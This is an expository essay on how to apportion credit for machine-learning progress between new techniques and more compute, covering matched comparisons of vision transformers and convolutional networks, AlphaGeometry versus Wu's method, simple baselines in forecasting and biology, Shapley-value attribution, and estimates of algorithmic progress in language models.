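The best-studied matched comparison concerns the transformer. It had dominated language processing for some years before *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied it to photographs with as few changes as possible. The resulting Vision Transformer, or ViT, cuts an image into small squares, typically 16 pixels wide, and processes the sequence of squares as if they were words. Every layer of a convolutional network is built on the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together, whereas a ViT has to learn most of that from examples.

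The largest ViT named 88.55% of ImageNet photographs correctly with one guess each. In a step called *pre-training*, it had first learned from JFT-300M, a private Google collection of 303 million labelled images. The best convolutional network with the same pre-training scored 87.54%, and another, which used the JFT images without their labels, scored about 88.5%. The ViT took far less compute to train, 2,500 core-days on Google's chips (one core-day is one processor core running for a day), against 9,900 and 12,300 for the two convolutional networks.

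Dosovitskiy and colleagues warned that training schedules and other settings might explain part of this difference, so they ran a controlled test. They pre-trained ViTs and ResNets, the standard convolutional design since 2015, on the same images, and the ViTs needed a quarter to half as much compute to reach the same average score on five datasets. The ranking could reverse with less data. One ViT did better than a comparable ResNet after training on 90 million images, but much worse after training on 9 million.

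The test matched compute and data but gave the convolutional side a five-year-old design with a few updates, so it left open how much better that side could have done. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) modernised a ResNet-50 step by step without adding attention. Their target was Swin-T, a small transformer that restricts attention to local windows and scored 81.3% with the same 4.5 billion operations per image. They trained each version with three random seeds and averaged the results.

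| Convolutional network after each change | Accuracy (%) | Swin-T's lead |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original training | 76.1 | 5.2 |
| Training methods from vision transformers | 78.8 | 2.5 |
| Layers redistributed, image cut into patches | 79.5 | 1.8 |
| Separate filters for each channel, wider layers | 80.5 | 0.8 |
| Blocks that widen in the middle | 80.6 | 0.7 |
| Filters moved and enlarged from 3×3 to 7×7 | 80.6 | 0.7 |
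| Fewer activation functions | 81.3 | 0.0 |
| Fewer normalisation layers, of a newer type | 81.5 | −0.2 |
| Separate layers for shrinking the image | 82.0 | −0.7 |

Changing the training alone closed more than half of the gap. The new training used 300 passes through the data instead of 90, a newer optimiser and much heavier data augmentation. An analyst who compared Swin-T with the published ResNet-50 would have credited the transformer's design with all 5.2 points, although 2.7 of them came from training methods that worked just as well on the old network.

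The final 0.7-point lead of the convolutional network, which Liu and colleagues named ConvNeXt, deserves less weight because they chose which changes to keep by looking at accuracy, and some of the lead may come from that selection. Their comparison with the plain ViT is a better test of attention itself. They arranged ConvNeXt blocks in the ViT's layout, with nearly the same number of operations, and the two designs scored within 0.2 points of each other at all three sizes. Attention therefore seems to have added little or nothing to accuracy at this scale.

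Liu and colleagues acknowledged that scale was the real test, since supporters of the ViT expected it to pull ahead with more data and compute. ConvNeXt kept its narrow lead when both sides were pre-trained on 14 million images, with the large versions reaching 87.5% and 87.3% accuracy. But that dataset was far smaller than JFT.

Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) ran the larger test in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*. They pre-trained NFNet, a convolutional design from about the same time as the first ViT papers, on about 4 billion labelled images. They changed only simple settings, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data.

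| Network | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Pre-training on TPU-v4 (core-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | 90.3 | 110,000 |
| ViT-g/14 | 90.2 | 120,000 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | 90.3 | 130,000 |
| ViT-G/14 | 90.45 | 280,000 |

One extra form of augmentation raised NFNet to 90.4%. The comparison is imperfect, because the ViT scores came from earlier publications that used a smaller collection of 3 billion images, and three of the four researchers had helped design NFNet. Smith and colleagues had also optimised NFNet for the TPU-v4. They estimate that on the older TPU-v3 it would have needed about 250,000 core-hours (the paper prints "250", evidently omitting a "k"). ViT-g/14 took 210,000 on that chip, so NFNet needs slightly fewer core-hours than ViT on the TPU-v4 but slightly more on the TPU-v3.

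Even so, very little of the original efficiency claim holds up on ImageNet. The fourfold saving over the best rivals became two- to fourfold in a controlled test against ResNets, and almost nothing against a strong convolutional network. Smith and colleagues conclude that compute and data matter most for any sensibly designed network, but that may go a little too far, since they tested only one benchmark.

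### Image comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Later work supports a tie on classification and shows differences elsewhere. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a family of ViTs and ConvNeXts that all learned by imitating the same very large ViT. The results for images 512 pixels wide also show how much the choice of match matters:

| Student network | Parameters (millions) | Operations (billions) | ImageNet, cleaned labels | ObjectNet | ADE20k |
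|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S+ | 29 | 79 | 88.0 | 54.6 | 48.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89 | 81 | 89.2 | 61.3 | 46.3 |
| ViT-B | 86 | 216 | 89.3 | 64.1 | 51.8 |

ObjectNet tests recognition of objects in unusual positions, and ADE20k tests the labelling of every pixel in an image. With equal numbers of parameters, the ViT scores higher than the ConvNeXt on both and is level with it on ImageNet. With equal numbers of operations, the ConvNeXt scores higher on ImageNet and ObjectNet, by 6.7 points on the latter, while the ViT still leads by 2.5 points on ADE20k. The teacher was a ViT, which may have favoured the ViT students.

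Elsewhere the winner depends on the task. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) found that ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, consistently beat a ViT of about the same size. *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?* (2026) matched pre-training and measured how well each network's features predicted finger positions. The convolutional network's features explained 40.5% of the variation and the ViT's explained 37.9%. More pre-training data raised the convolutional network's result by 5 percentage points, about twice the difference between the designs. In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025), however, ViTs beat convolutional networks at all three sizes on a set of abstract visual puzzles.

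In *ViT-5*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) modernised the ViT with changes that language researchers had made since 2020. Their base model scored 84.2% on ImageNet with 17.9 billion operations, against 83.8% for a ConvNeXt with 15.4 billion. But the ConvNeXt was the 2022 version, so this time the convolutional network had missed four years of improvements.

Many developers switched to transformers even though the two designs are so close. Smith and colleagues suggest they did so partly because a transformer can use similar components for images and text. Wang and colleagues note that recent large models combining images and text still use essentially the original ViT. A technique can take over a field because it is convenient, so its popularity is weak evidence of how much accuracy it added.

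### AlphaGeometry and a method from the 1970s

AlphaGeometry, which Trieu Trinh and colleagues introduced in January 2024, applied a language model to geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). A *symbolic engine*, a program that applies fixed rules to the facts of a problem until it can deduce nothing new, does most of the reasoning. Hard problems often require an extra geometric point that isn't in the problem statement. The language model, trained on 100 million computer-generated examples, suggests such points, and the engine tries again after each one.

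The system solved 25 of 30 past IMO problems. Trinh and colleagues also tested the engine without the system's language model. The engine solved 14 problems alone, which is more than half of the system's total. It solved 15 with suggestions from the general-purpose model GPT-4, and 18 with hand-written rules for adding points. So the system's language model added 11 problems over the engine alone, but only 7 over the engine with hand-written rules.

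The AlphaGeometry paper compared its system with Wu's method, a 1970s technique that turns a geometry problem into polynomial equations that a computer can solve mechanically. It reported that Wu's method solved 10 of 30 problems. When Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues reran the method for *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (2024), it solved 15, although their software couldn't express 4 of the 30. On a laptop, 14 of the 15 took less than five seconds each. Running Wu's method alongside AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine, with five minutes per problem and no language model, solved 21.

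That reduces the language model's lead from 11 problems to 4, even though the classical programs had far less run-time compute. But Wu's method also solved two problems that AlphaGeometry had not, so adding it to the full system raised the total to 27. When both systems include Wu's method, the language model adds 6 problems. That seems the fairest figure of the four, because it compares the best combination with and without the language model.

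Later work reduced the language model's share of the credit much further. Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, found an error in one of AlphaGeometry's proofs, which lowers its score to 24. They then built a system with no neural network. It solved 25 problems when it added points at random, and 28 when it used rules that favour promising points, such as a place where three lines meet.

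Duan and colleagues had changed both the engine and the suggestions. Their engine could handle two names for the same point, and it took 1.75 seconds per problem on average, compared with 42.77 for AlphaGeometry's. At that speed, a program can try about 24 random points in the time AlphaGeometry's engine took to test one good suggestion. The language model was probably most useful when the engine was slow, which is another interaction between a technique and compute.

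DeepMind's successor to AlphaGeometry also changed several things at once. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) report in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* that it solved 84% of all IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, against 54% for the original. They used a stronger language model, enlarged the training data tenfold, made the engine over 300 times faster and changed the search. They also extended the formal language for stating the problems, so that it covered 88% of them instead of 66%.

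By a rough calculation, the wider language could explain 18 of the 30 percentage points gained. The original system could express 66% of the problems and solved 54%, which is 82% of those it could express. At that rate, it would have solved 72% of all problems with the new language. This estimate is probably too high, since the newly covered problems may be harder.

AlphaGeometry2 and a rival, TongGeometry, have since solved all 30 problems in the original test, and both use neural networks. General-purpose models have also reached gold-medal level on the whole olympiad without a symbolic engine, the component that in 2024 seemed to deserve most of the credit for machine geometry. According to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each earned full marks on five problems at IMO 2025, writing their proofs in ordinary language.

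### Imports that lost to simple baselines

The older methods for images and geometry were sophisticated, but in some other fields imported neural networks have had difficulty outperforming methods that can be written in one line of algebra.

Forecasters of electricity use, traffic and similar series adopted transformers around 2020. Zeng and colleagues doubted that attention explained the improvement, as they set out in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (2022). The older methods in those comparisons predicted one step ahead, then used that prediction to make the next, so their errors built up. The transformers predicted every future step at once. Zeng and colleagues therefore tested the simplest possible model that also predicts everything at once,

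$$\hat{X}_i = W X_i,$$

where $X_i$ is the recent history of one series, $\hat{X}_i$ is the forecast and $W$ is a table of weights. With 336 past readings and 96 future ones, $W$ has 32,256 entries. A variant called DLinear first splits the series into a trend and a remainder. On nine standard datasets these linear models beat the transformers of the time, and *EMForecaster* (2025) also describes DLinear as better than many leading transformers on standard benchmarks.

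Supporters of transformers replied with better ones, the best known of which is PatchTST, published by Nie and colleagues in 2023. It splits a series into short segments, much as a ViT splits an image into patches, and generally beat DLinear on the same kind of benchmark. The linear models' results therefore showed that the first transformers had received credit for a change in forecasting strategy that didn't require a transformer, but they didn't prove that transformers can't forecast.

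In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed 76 articles reporting that machine learning outperformed a standard numerical method at solving equations for fluids. They found that 60 of the articles (79%) used a weak baseline. Some compared the two methods at neither equal accuracy nor equal running time, for instance by timing the standard solver at a much finer resolution than the network could match. Others used a standard solver that was slow for the problem. They also found signs that researchers often leave negative results unpublished.

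The 60 claims in the count may still be true, but their evidence can't support them. Beating another neural network doesn't supply the missing evidence. *Training Transformers for Mesh-Based Simulations* (2025) shows transformers clearly beating an older type of network with the same operations, which is good evidence about the two networks but doesn't show how either compares with numerical solvers.

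In biology, several groups have built *foundation models*, which are large networks pre-trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. They pre-trained transformers on tens of millions of cells, partly to predict how a cell's gene activity will change when an experimenter switches one or two genes on or off. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared five foundation models and two other deep networks with simple baselines. For a pair of genes, one baseline just added up the effects of changing each gene alone. None of the seven networks outperformed the baselines.

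*Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) reports that a simple method also beat the leading networks. *Systema* reports that plain averages performed comparably to three established models on ten datasets. An average can do well because the altered cells in an experiment tend to differ from untouched cells in similar ways, whichever gene the experimenter changed. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* describes the first single-gene tests of GEARS, one of those three models. Its developers compared it with another deep network, a prediction of no change, and a method that spreads effects through a gene network, but not with the average of the altered cells.

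The dispute is still open. Foundation models do better in some recent benchmarks that use other measures of accuracy, and the review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* concludes that "the jury is still out". But the standard of comparison for new methods has risen. *PerturbNet predicts single-cell responses to unseen chemical and genetic perturbations*, which presents a newer deep network, includes the linear baseline of Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues in its comparisons.

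### When the older method borrows from the newer one

Defenders of an imported technique can fairly reply to many of these results that the strengthened baseline is no longer the old method and might not exist without the import. Liu and colleagues say they adapted every design choice in ConvNeXt from vision transformers. Zeng and colleagues took DLinear's split into trend and remainder from two transformer papers, and *Model scale versus domain knowledge in statistical forecasting of chaotic systems* (2023) describes such linear models as ablations of the transformer. The classical combination that solved 21 geometry problems includes rules for chasing angles and distances that AlphaGeometry's developers had added to the engine.

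The objection is correct about history, so a tie today can't show that the older method would have reached the same performance alone. But it doesn't affect the claim about what the technique adds when everything else is fixed. If a network without attention matches one with it, attention gives the second network no advantage, wherever the other parts came from. Transformers have also borrowed from convolutional networks, as Swin-T did with its local windows and shrinking stages.

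Analysts can also check when each part of a method was first studied. Liu and colleagues note that researchers had already studied each of ConvNeXt's design choices separately in convolutional networks over the previous decade. The ViT gave researchers a reason to combine them, and nobody knows how long that would otherwise have taken. The gene averages use nothing from foundation models, so the objection doesn't apply to them. It applies in part to PerturbNet's linear baselines, because one of them takes its description of each mutation from ESM, a language model for proteins.

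The best evidence about what caused a past jump comes from older methods that nobody rebuilt with ideas from the new one. Wu's method solved 15 geometry problems without help from AlphaGeometry, one more than AlphaGeometry's engine could solve alone. In image recognition, the comparison is with NFNet, a convolutional network that probably borrowed little from the ViT because it appeared so soon afterward. *CoAtNet* (2021) lists a version of NFNet that was pre-trained on JFT-300M, the same dataset as the first ViT, and scored 89.2% after 1,860 core-days. The ViT had scored 88.55% after 2,500 core-days. Convolutional networks therefore passed the ViT's original result within a year, with less compute.

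## Dividing credit when the technique and compute depend on each other

A matched comparison measures what a technique adds at one level of compute. At another level it may add much more or much less, and a field that imports a technique often gets a far bigger compute budget at about the same time. Suppose the scores in such a field look like this:

| | Old compute | New compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 40 | 50 |
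| New method | 45 | 80 |

The score has risen by 40 points, from 40 to 80. An analyst who counts the technique first credits it with 5 of them, because it raises the score from 40 to 45 on the old compute. An analyst who counts it last credits it with 30, because it raises the score from 50 to 80 on the new compute. Compute likewise gets 10 points when counted first and 35 when counted last. All four numbers are correct, but they depend on the order because the two changes add only 15 points separately. The other 25 come from an interaction that occurs only when both are present.

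The *Shapley value* of a cause is the average gain it adds across every order in which the causes could be introduced. With two causes there are two orders. The technique adds 5 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so it gets $(5+30)/2=17.5$ points. Compute adds 10 points if it comes first and 35 if it comes second, so it gets $(10+35)/2=22.5$. These shares add up to the 40 points actually gained, whereas the credits for AlexNet's network and dropout, each measured by the loss when that part is removed, do not add up to the total gain.

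For $n$ causes, let $v(S)$ be the score when only the causes in the set $S$ are in place. The Shapley value of cause $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The term in square brackets is what cause $i$ adds to the causes already in $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those causes come before $i$. With three causes, there are six orders, and the analyst needs a score for each of the eight combinations of causes.

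### A fair division is not a causal fact

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised the rule in 1953 to divide a coalition's winnings among its members. It follows from four conditions. The shares must add up to the whole gain. Causes that contribute equally in every combination must get equal shares, and a cause that never adds anything must get nothing. If the analyst adds the scores of two tests together, each cause's share of the combined gain must equal the sum of its shares on the two tests. Only Shapley's rule meets all four conditions, which is a good reason to use it when an analyst has to divide credit.

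But the conditions concern fairness and don't describe how the improvement came about. With two causes, the rule splits the interaction evenly, so the technique gets its own 5 points plus half of the 25, though nothing in the experiment favours an even split. Someone who thinks the new compute was coming anyway might reasonably give the technique all 25, but they would need historical evidence for that belief.

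The Shapley values can be the same whether or not the technique and compute interact. Suppose that in a second field the old method with the old compute also scores 40, the new method alone scores 57.5, new compute alone scores 62.5, and both together score 80. The two separate gains add up to the joint gain, so there is no interaction, but the Shapley values are again 17.5 and 22.5. A laboratory with only the old compute would gain 17.5 points by adopting the technique in this field and only 5 in the first one.

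The shares also depend on how the analyst lists the causes. Suppose the new compute in the first field consists of new chips and new software to run them, and neither has any effect without the other. If the analyst counts chips and software as separate causes, chips, software and the technique each get 13.3 points. The technique's credit falls by 4.2 points although no score has changed. Anyone who publishes Shapley values should therefore also publish the full table of scores.

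### Old and new solvers on old and new machines

Filling in such a table means running the old method on new compute and the new method on old compute. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, did this for SAT solvers, programs that take a logical formula with many true-or-false variables and look for values that make it true. They chose three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019, and ran all six on a Pentium III from 1999 and a Xeon server from 2019. Each solver had 900 seconds for each of 200 problems. The averages were:

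| Problems solved, out of 200 | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers | 94 | 191 |

The new solvers add 41 problems on the old machine and 111 on the new one, an average (the Shapley value) of 76. The new machine adds 27 problems with the old solvers and 97 with the new ones, for a Shapley value of 62. The interaction between solvers and machine accounts for 70 of the 138 extra problems, so about half of two decades' progress can't be credited to either one alone.

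Fichte and colleagues presented the experiment as a contest between new solvers on the old machine, which scored 94, and old solvers on the new machine, which scored 80. With two causes, the difference between these scores always equals the difference between the Shapley values, so it shows which cause deserves more credit under Shapley's rule. But the two scores alone give no information about the interaction between the causes.

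Which team wins depends on the scoring. When Fichte and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of a team's three solvers solved it, both teams solved 124, so by that measure solvers and machines deserve equal credit. The gains from new hardware also varied widely between programs, which the averages don't show. Grasp, from 1996, solved 73 problems on the old machine and 76 on the new one, while siege, from 2003, went from 37 to 93.

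The most extreme interaction involves a solver by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, based on a method from the early 1960s. It solved 6 problems on the old machine. Adding a preprocessor, which simplifies the formula before the search starts, reduced that to 4, so an engineer who tested the preprocessor in 1999 would have had good reason to reject it. Moving to the new machine without the preprocessor also reduced the total to 4, but with both, the solver solved 45.

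This kind of experiment, a *crossed design*, tests new programs on old machines they may not suit, and more careful work can't remove that problem. MapleSat19, which won the 2019 solver competition, solved 195 problems on the new machine, more than any other program, but only 77 on the old one, fewer than the other two new solvers. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it for modern hardware. Somebody applying the same ideas in 1999 would have written a different program, probably one that suited the old machine better. Both machines also ran modern operating systems and compilers, so the experiment doesn't measure what those contributed.

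### Estimating the combinations nobody ran

AI researchers rarely have results for every combination of technique and compute, because few people would spend a modern training budget on a 2012 design. Instead, they can fit a statistical model to published systems and use it to predict how the missing combinations would have scored.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, did this with a dataset built from 124 image classifiers. They modelled $P$, the share of ImageNet photographs that a system names correctly with one guess, as

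$$P=\sigma(C)\,\sigma(D),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

$$C=\alpha_1+\alpha_{\text{year}}(\text{year}-2012)+\alpha_{\text{compute}}\log(\text{compute}),$$

$$D=\beta_1+\beta_{\text{year}}(\text{year}-2012)+\beta_{\text{data}}\log(\text{data}).$$

$C$ and $D$ are effective compute and effective data. Each can rise with the actual quantity and with the date, which is a proxy for methods. If a later system does better than its compute and number of training images predict, the regression attributes the difference to better methods. By this measure, better methods halved the compute needed for a given accuracy about every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

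Erdil and Besiroglu then averaged over the six orders in which date, compute and data could change. Some of the resulting shares are:

| From | To | Methods (%) | Compute (%) | Data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 64.9 | 35.1 | none |
| AlexNet | ViT-H/14 | 43.7 | 44.4 | 11.9 |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 24.9 | 49.8 | 25.4 |

ViT-H/14 is the largest of the original Vision Transformers, and ResNeXt-101 and BiT-L are convolutional networks. Across all the pairs, methods get between 25% and 70% of the credit, generally less in the later comparisons. The shares hardly change if the analyst measures accuracy in log-odds instead of percentages, but they still depend on predicted scores. Nobody had trained AlexNet's design with a Vision Transformer's compute, so that score is an estimate from the regression.

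Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied the same approach to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Their measure is the *loss*, which is lower when a model is better at predicting the next piece of text. If $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the amount of training text and $t$ the number of years since a starting date, the core of their model is

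$$L=A\,(N e^{gt})^{-\alpha}+B\,(D e^{ht})^{-\beta}.$$

A larger network reduces the first term and more text reduces the second. Better methods shrink both a little every year by making parameters more effective at the rate $g$ and text more effective at the rate $h$. In the preferred version, methods halved the compute needed every 8.4 months (interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). Ho and colleagues extended the trend from 2014 to 2023 and got a *compute-equivalent gain* of about 22,000, meaning that the methods of 2014 would need about 22,000 times as much compute to match those of 2023. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same years.

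Using Shapley values, Ho and colleagues attribute 60% to 95% of the improvement to larger networks and more text, and 5% to 40% to methods. Methods account for 33% of the improvement between a recurrent network of 2012 and a transformer of 2018, and about 7% between that transformer and GPT-3. To estimate the effect of the transformer itself, they added a term that lowers the loss by a fixed proportion. They found a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. On a logarithmic scale, the 7.2 estimate is about a fifth of all algorithmic progress over the period.

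Ho and colleagues were cautious about the figure of 22,000, since no pair of models in their data showed a gain of even 10,000. Their formula assumes that a year's better methods multiply effective compute by the same factor at every scale. They also tried versions in which the exponents changed over time, and these fitted nearly as well. The published record therefore makes it hard to tell whether methods help everyone equally or help mainly the largest training runs. The direct comparisons of individual models in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) don't help much either, because they give rates of progress that differ sixteenfold and cover too few models to test whether the rate depends on scale.

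Erdil and Besiroglu had already seen a warning sign in image recognition when they recalculated the rate of progress for different target accuracies. The compute needed to reach 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed to reach 88% halved about every three weeks. Early designs can reach an easy target with extra compute but may never reach a hard one, so methods get nearly all the credit for the hard one.

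### When laboratories choose their own compute

The regressions have another problem, which more data of the same kind would not solve. Laboratories in the same year don't all have equally good methods, and they decide how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, works through the consequences for a simplified version of the language regression. Suppose the true relationship is

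$$\ln L=\ln B-\beta\,(\ln D+ht+\varepsilon),$$

where $\varepsilon$ measures how much better a laboratory's methods are than the average for that year. The regression has no data on $\varepsilon$. If laboratories with better methods also use more text, the regression credits the text with some of what the methods did. Its estimate of $\beta$ is then too high. Its estimate of $h$, the rate of algorithmic progress, is too low, because it comes from dividing the yearly fall in $\ln L$ by $\beta$.

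The bias could equally go the other way. A laboratory with better methods may win with little data, while its rivals try to compensate by using more. In Whitfill's simulations, where the true rate is 45% a year, the estimate is 16.5% when the correlation between methods and data is 0.5, and 93% when it is −0.5.

Whitfill compares the regression with experiments to find the direction of the regression's error. $\beta$ is about 0.37 in experiments where researchers vary the amount of text themselves and keep the method fixed, but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' regression. Taken at face value, the regression overstates the yearly rate about ninefold, which is a huge error for a rate that compounds. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, and it probably should not carry much weight, because the studies differ in many other ways and Ho and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the sizes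 of the models in their data. The general objection is stronger than this estimate and applies to almost any study that infers progress from systems whose developers chose their own budgets.

### Gains that grow with compute

An experimenter can avoid this bias by choosing the methods and the compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to find out where the factor of 22,000 came from. They first ran ablations on a 3.6-million-parameter transformer, replacing newer components with older ones and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

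No single component helped as much as doubling the compute. Normalising the signals before each step instead of after it was equivalent to using 1.87 times the compute, and replacing a simpler optimiser with AdamW was equivalent to using 1.67 times. A newer way of marking word positions was equivalent to 1.44 times, and a newer activation function to 1.17 times.

The gains from separate components also didn't multiply. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer with four components returned to roughly their 2017 state. Based on the separate ablations, the modern version should have been 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They then compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the kind of recurrent network that language researchers mostly used before transformers. Multiplying the separate gains predicts a 21.7-fold improvement, but the measured improvement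 was 7.9-fold. Almost all of that discrepancy comes from the same four components.

Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than in a Model T because the parts around it don't fit. An old component in a modern transformer has the same disadvantage, so each single ablation reflects the bad fit as well as the component's own weakness. The size of the discrepancy is uncertain because the joint gains depend on how they are estimated. Curves fitted across many network sizes give 1.33 for the four components and 7.9 for the whole change from the LSTM, while individual training runs give 2.7 and 5.9.

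Even with literature estimates for the changes they had not tested, Gundlach and colleagues could explain a gain of only about 76 at this small scale. They therefore trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and tuned the learning rate separately for each design. They estimated that 1.9 of the loss reflects the unpredictability of text, which no model can remove, and fitted the rest as a function of compute $C$:

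$$L_{\text{transformer}}-1.9=86.2\,C^{-0.093},\qquad L_{\text{LSTM}}-1.9=39.7\,C^{-0.067}.$$

Because its exponent is larger, a transformer improves more with each increase in compute. Reducing the remaining loss from 3.4 to 2.5 takes roughly 100 times as much compute with an LSTM but only about 27 times as much with a transformer. The transformer's compute-equivalent gain therefore rises from 7.9 at a remaining loss of 3.4 to 29 at 2.5. (The 7.9 is the joint gain calculated earlier at a total loss of 5.3, which is 3.4 after subtracting 1.9.) Extending the curves to 2017 budgets gives a gain of about 77.

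This is a *scale-dependent gain*. If $f(C)$ is the factor by which a transformer reduces the compute that an LSTM would need, setting the two losses equal gives

$$f(C)\propto C^{\,1-0.067/0.093}\approx C^{0.28},$$

so the gain nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute increases tenfold. The retro and modern transformers had almost the same exponent, 0.089 against 0.093, so the newer components seem to help by about the same factor at every size.

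Other techniques also gain value with scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, which saves memory and helps large models a great deal but small ones little. Layer normalisation, by contrast, has helped at every size.

Gundlach and colleagues identify one more scale-dependent change, which is in how developers divide compute between network size and training text rather than in the network's design. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on a larger network. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that developers should increase the network and the training text equally. The two recipes give similar results at the scales Kaplan's team had tested, but their results diverge as budgets grow.

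Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, extrapolated to a 2023 budget of $1.3\times10^{22}$ operations, replacing LSTMs with transformers trained on Kaplan's recipe gives a 352-fold gain. Switching to the Chinchilla recipe multiplies that by 3.7, and changes that don't depend on scale multiply it by another 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360-fold, 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000 from the regression. On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes account for 88% of the total, and the switch to the transformer alone accounts for 72%.

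The transformer deserves most of the credit for algorithmic progress in large language models, but only because developers had the compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at $10^{16}$ operations, all the methods together might give about a 20-fold gain. Moore's law, the historical doubling of computing power about every two years, would have given a 32-fold gain over a decade.

### Progress against which baseline?

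Scale-dependent gains make it hard to say how fast methods are improving, because the measured rate depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. All of them use a *mixture of experts*, a design that activates only part of the network for each piece of text. The researchers calculate that the models' compute-equivalent gain grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at 2 relative to an ordinary transformer with all its parts active, which implies no yearly progress.

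The models are the same in both cases, and their developers discover nothing new from year to year. The LSTM falls further behind as compute budgets grow. An analyst who uses it as the baseline records steady algorithmic progress, even though all of the gain comes from one change of design and growing compute. An analyst therefore has to name the baseline and the compute budget when saying how fast methods are improving.

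Analysts often write capability as $A\times T$, where $T$ is training compute and $A$ is whatever compute doesn't explain. This formula hides how much better methods and compute depend on each other. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts Gundlach and colleagues' case against it and offers an extreme alternative, $\min(A,T)\times T$, in which better methods help only if there is enough compute to use them. If $A$ and $T$ are both 10, capability is 100. Doubling $A$ alone leaves it at 100, doubling $T$ alone raises it to 200, and doubling both raises it to 400. The Shapley value of better methods is 100, even though adopting them without more compute would gain nothing.

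### How reliable is the reconstruction?

The experiments used small networks, the largest a transformer with about 29 million parameters. Applying the results to the compute budgets of 2023 means extrapolating over several orders of magnitude, so a modest error in the exponents becomes a large error in the total gain. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in each direction, keeping the measured loss at $10^{16}$ operations fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The regression's 22,000 is within that range, so the two studies are compatible on the total. Gundlach and colleagues had also reported 6,930 in an abstract for the ICML conference in 2026, before revising it to 3,360. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain when the exponents vary, which makes that finding more robust than the total.

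The comparison may also overstate the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap or even change the exponent, though they did check that one LSTM layer worked better than two. The comparison could also understate the transformer's advantage, because all the models read passages of only 128 tokens (words or parts of words), and transformers may be better than recurrent networks at using long passages.

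Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses an earlier version of the results, with larger totals, to calculate that methods halved the compute needed about every 7 months at the budgets developers actually had. With compute held at $10^{18}$ operations, the halving time is about 13 months, and most of that progress still comes from the transformer. Forethought also thinks that Gundlach and colleagues may have understated scale dependence. They give mixture of experts a constant factor of 2, while Forethought cites estimates of 7 at $10^{22}$ operations and 20 at $10^{20}$. Those two estimates disagree badly, but both studies found that the gain rises with compute.

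Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, goes further and calls the eight-month halving time mostly an artifact of the method. Byrnes, who claims no expertise in training language models, guesses that better learning algorithms, apart from the transformer, have added less than a factor of ten since 2018. Byrnes checks this against nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, for $73 of computing instead of about $43,000. The 600-fold drop in cost could combine factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from more efficient code and 8 from better data. This shows that the guess is possible but hardly tests it, because Byrnes could choose the four factors to fit.

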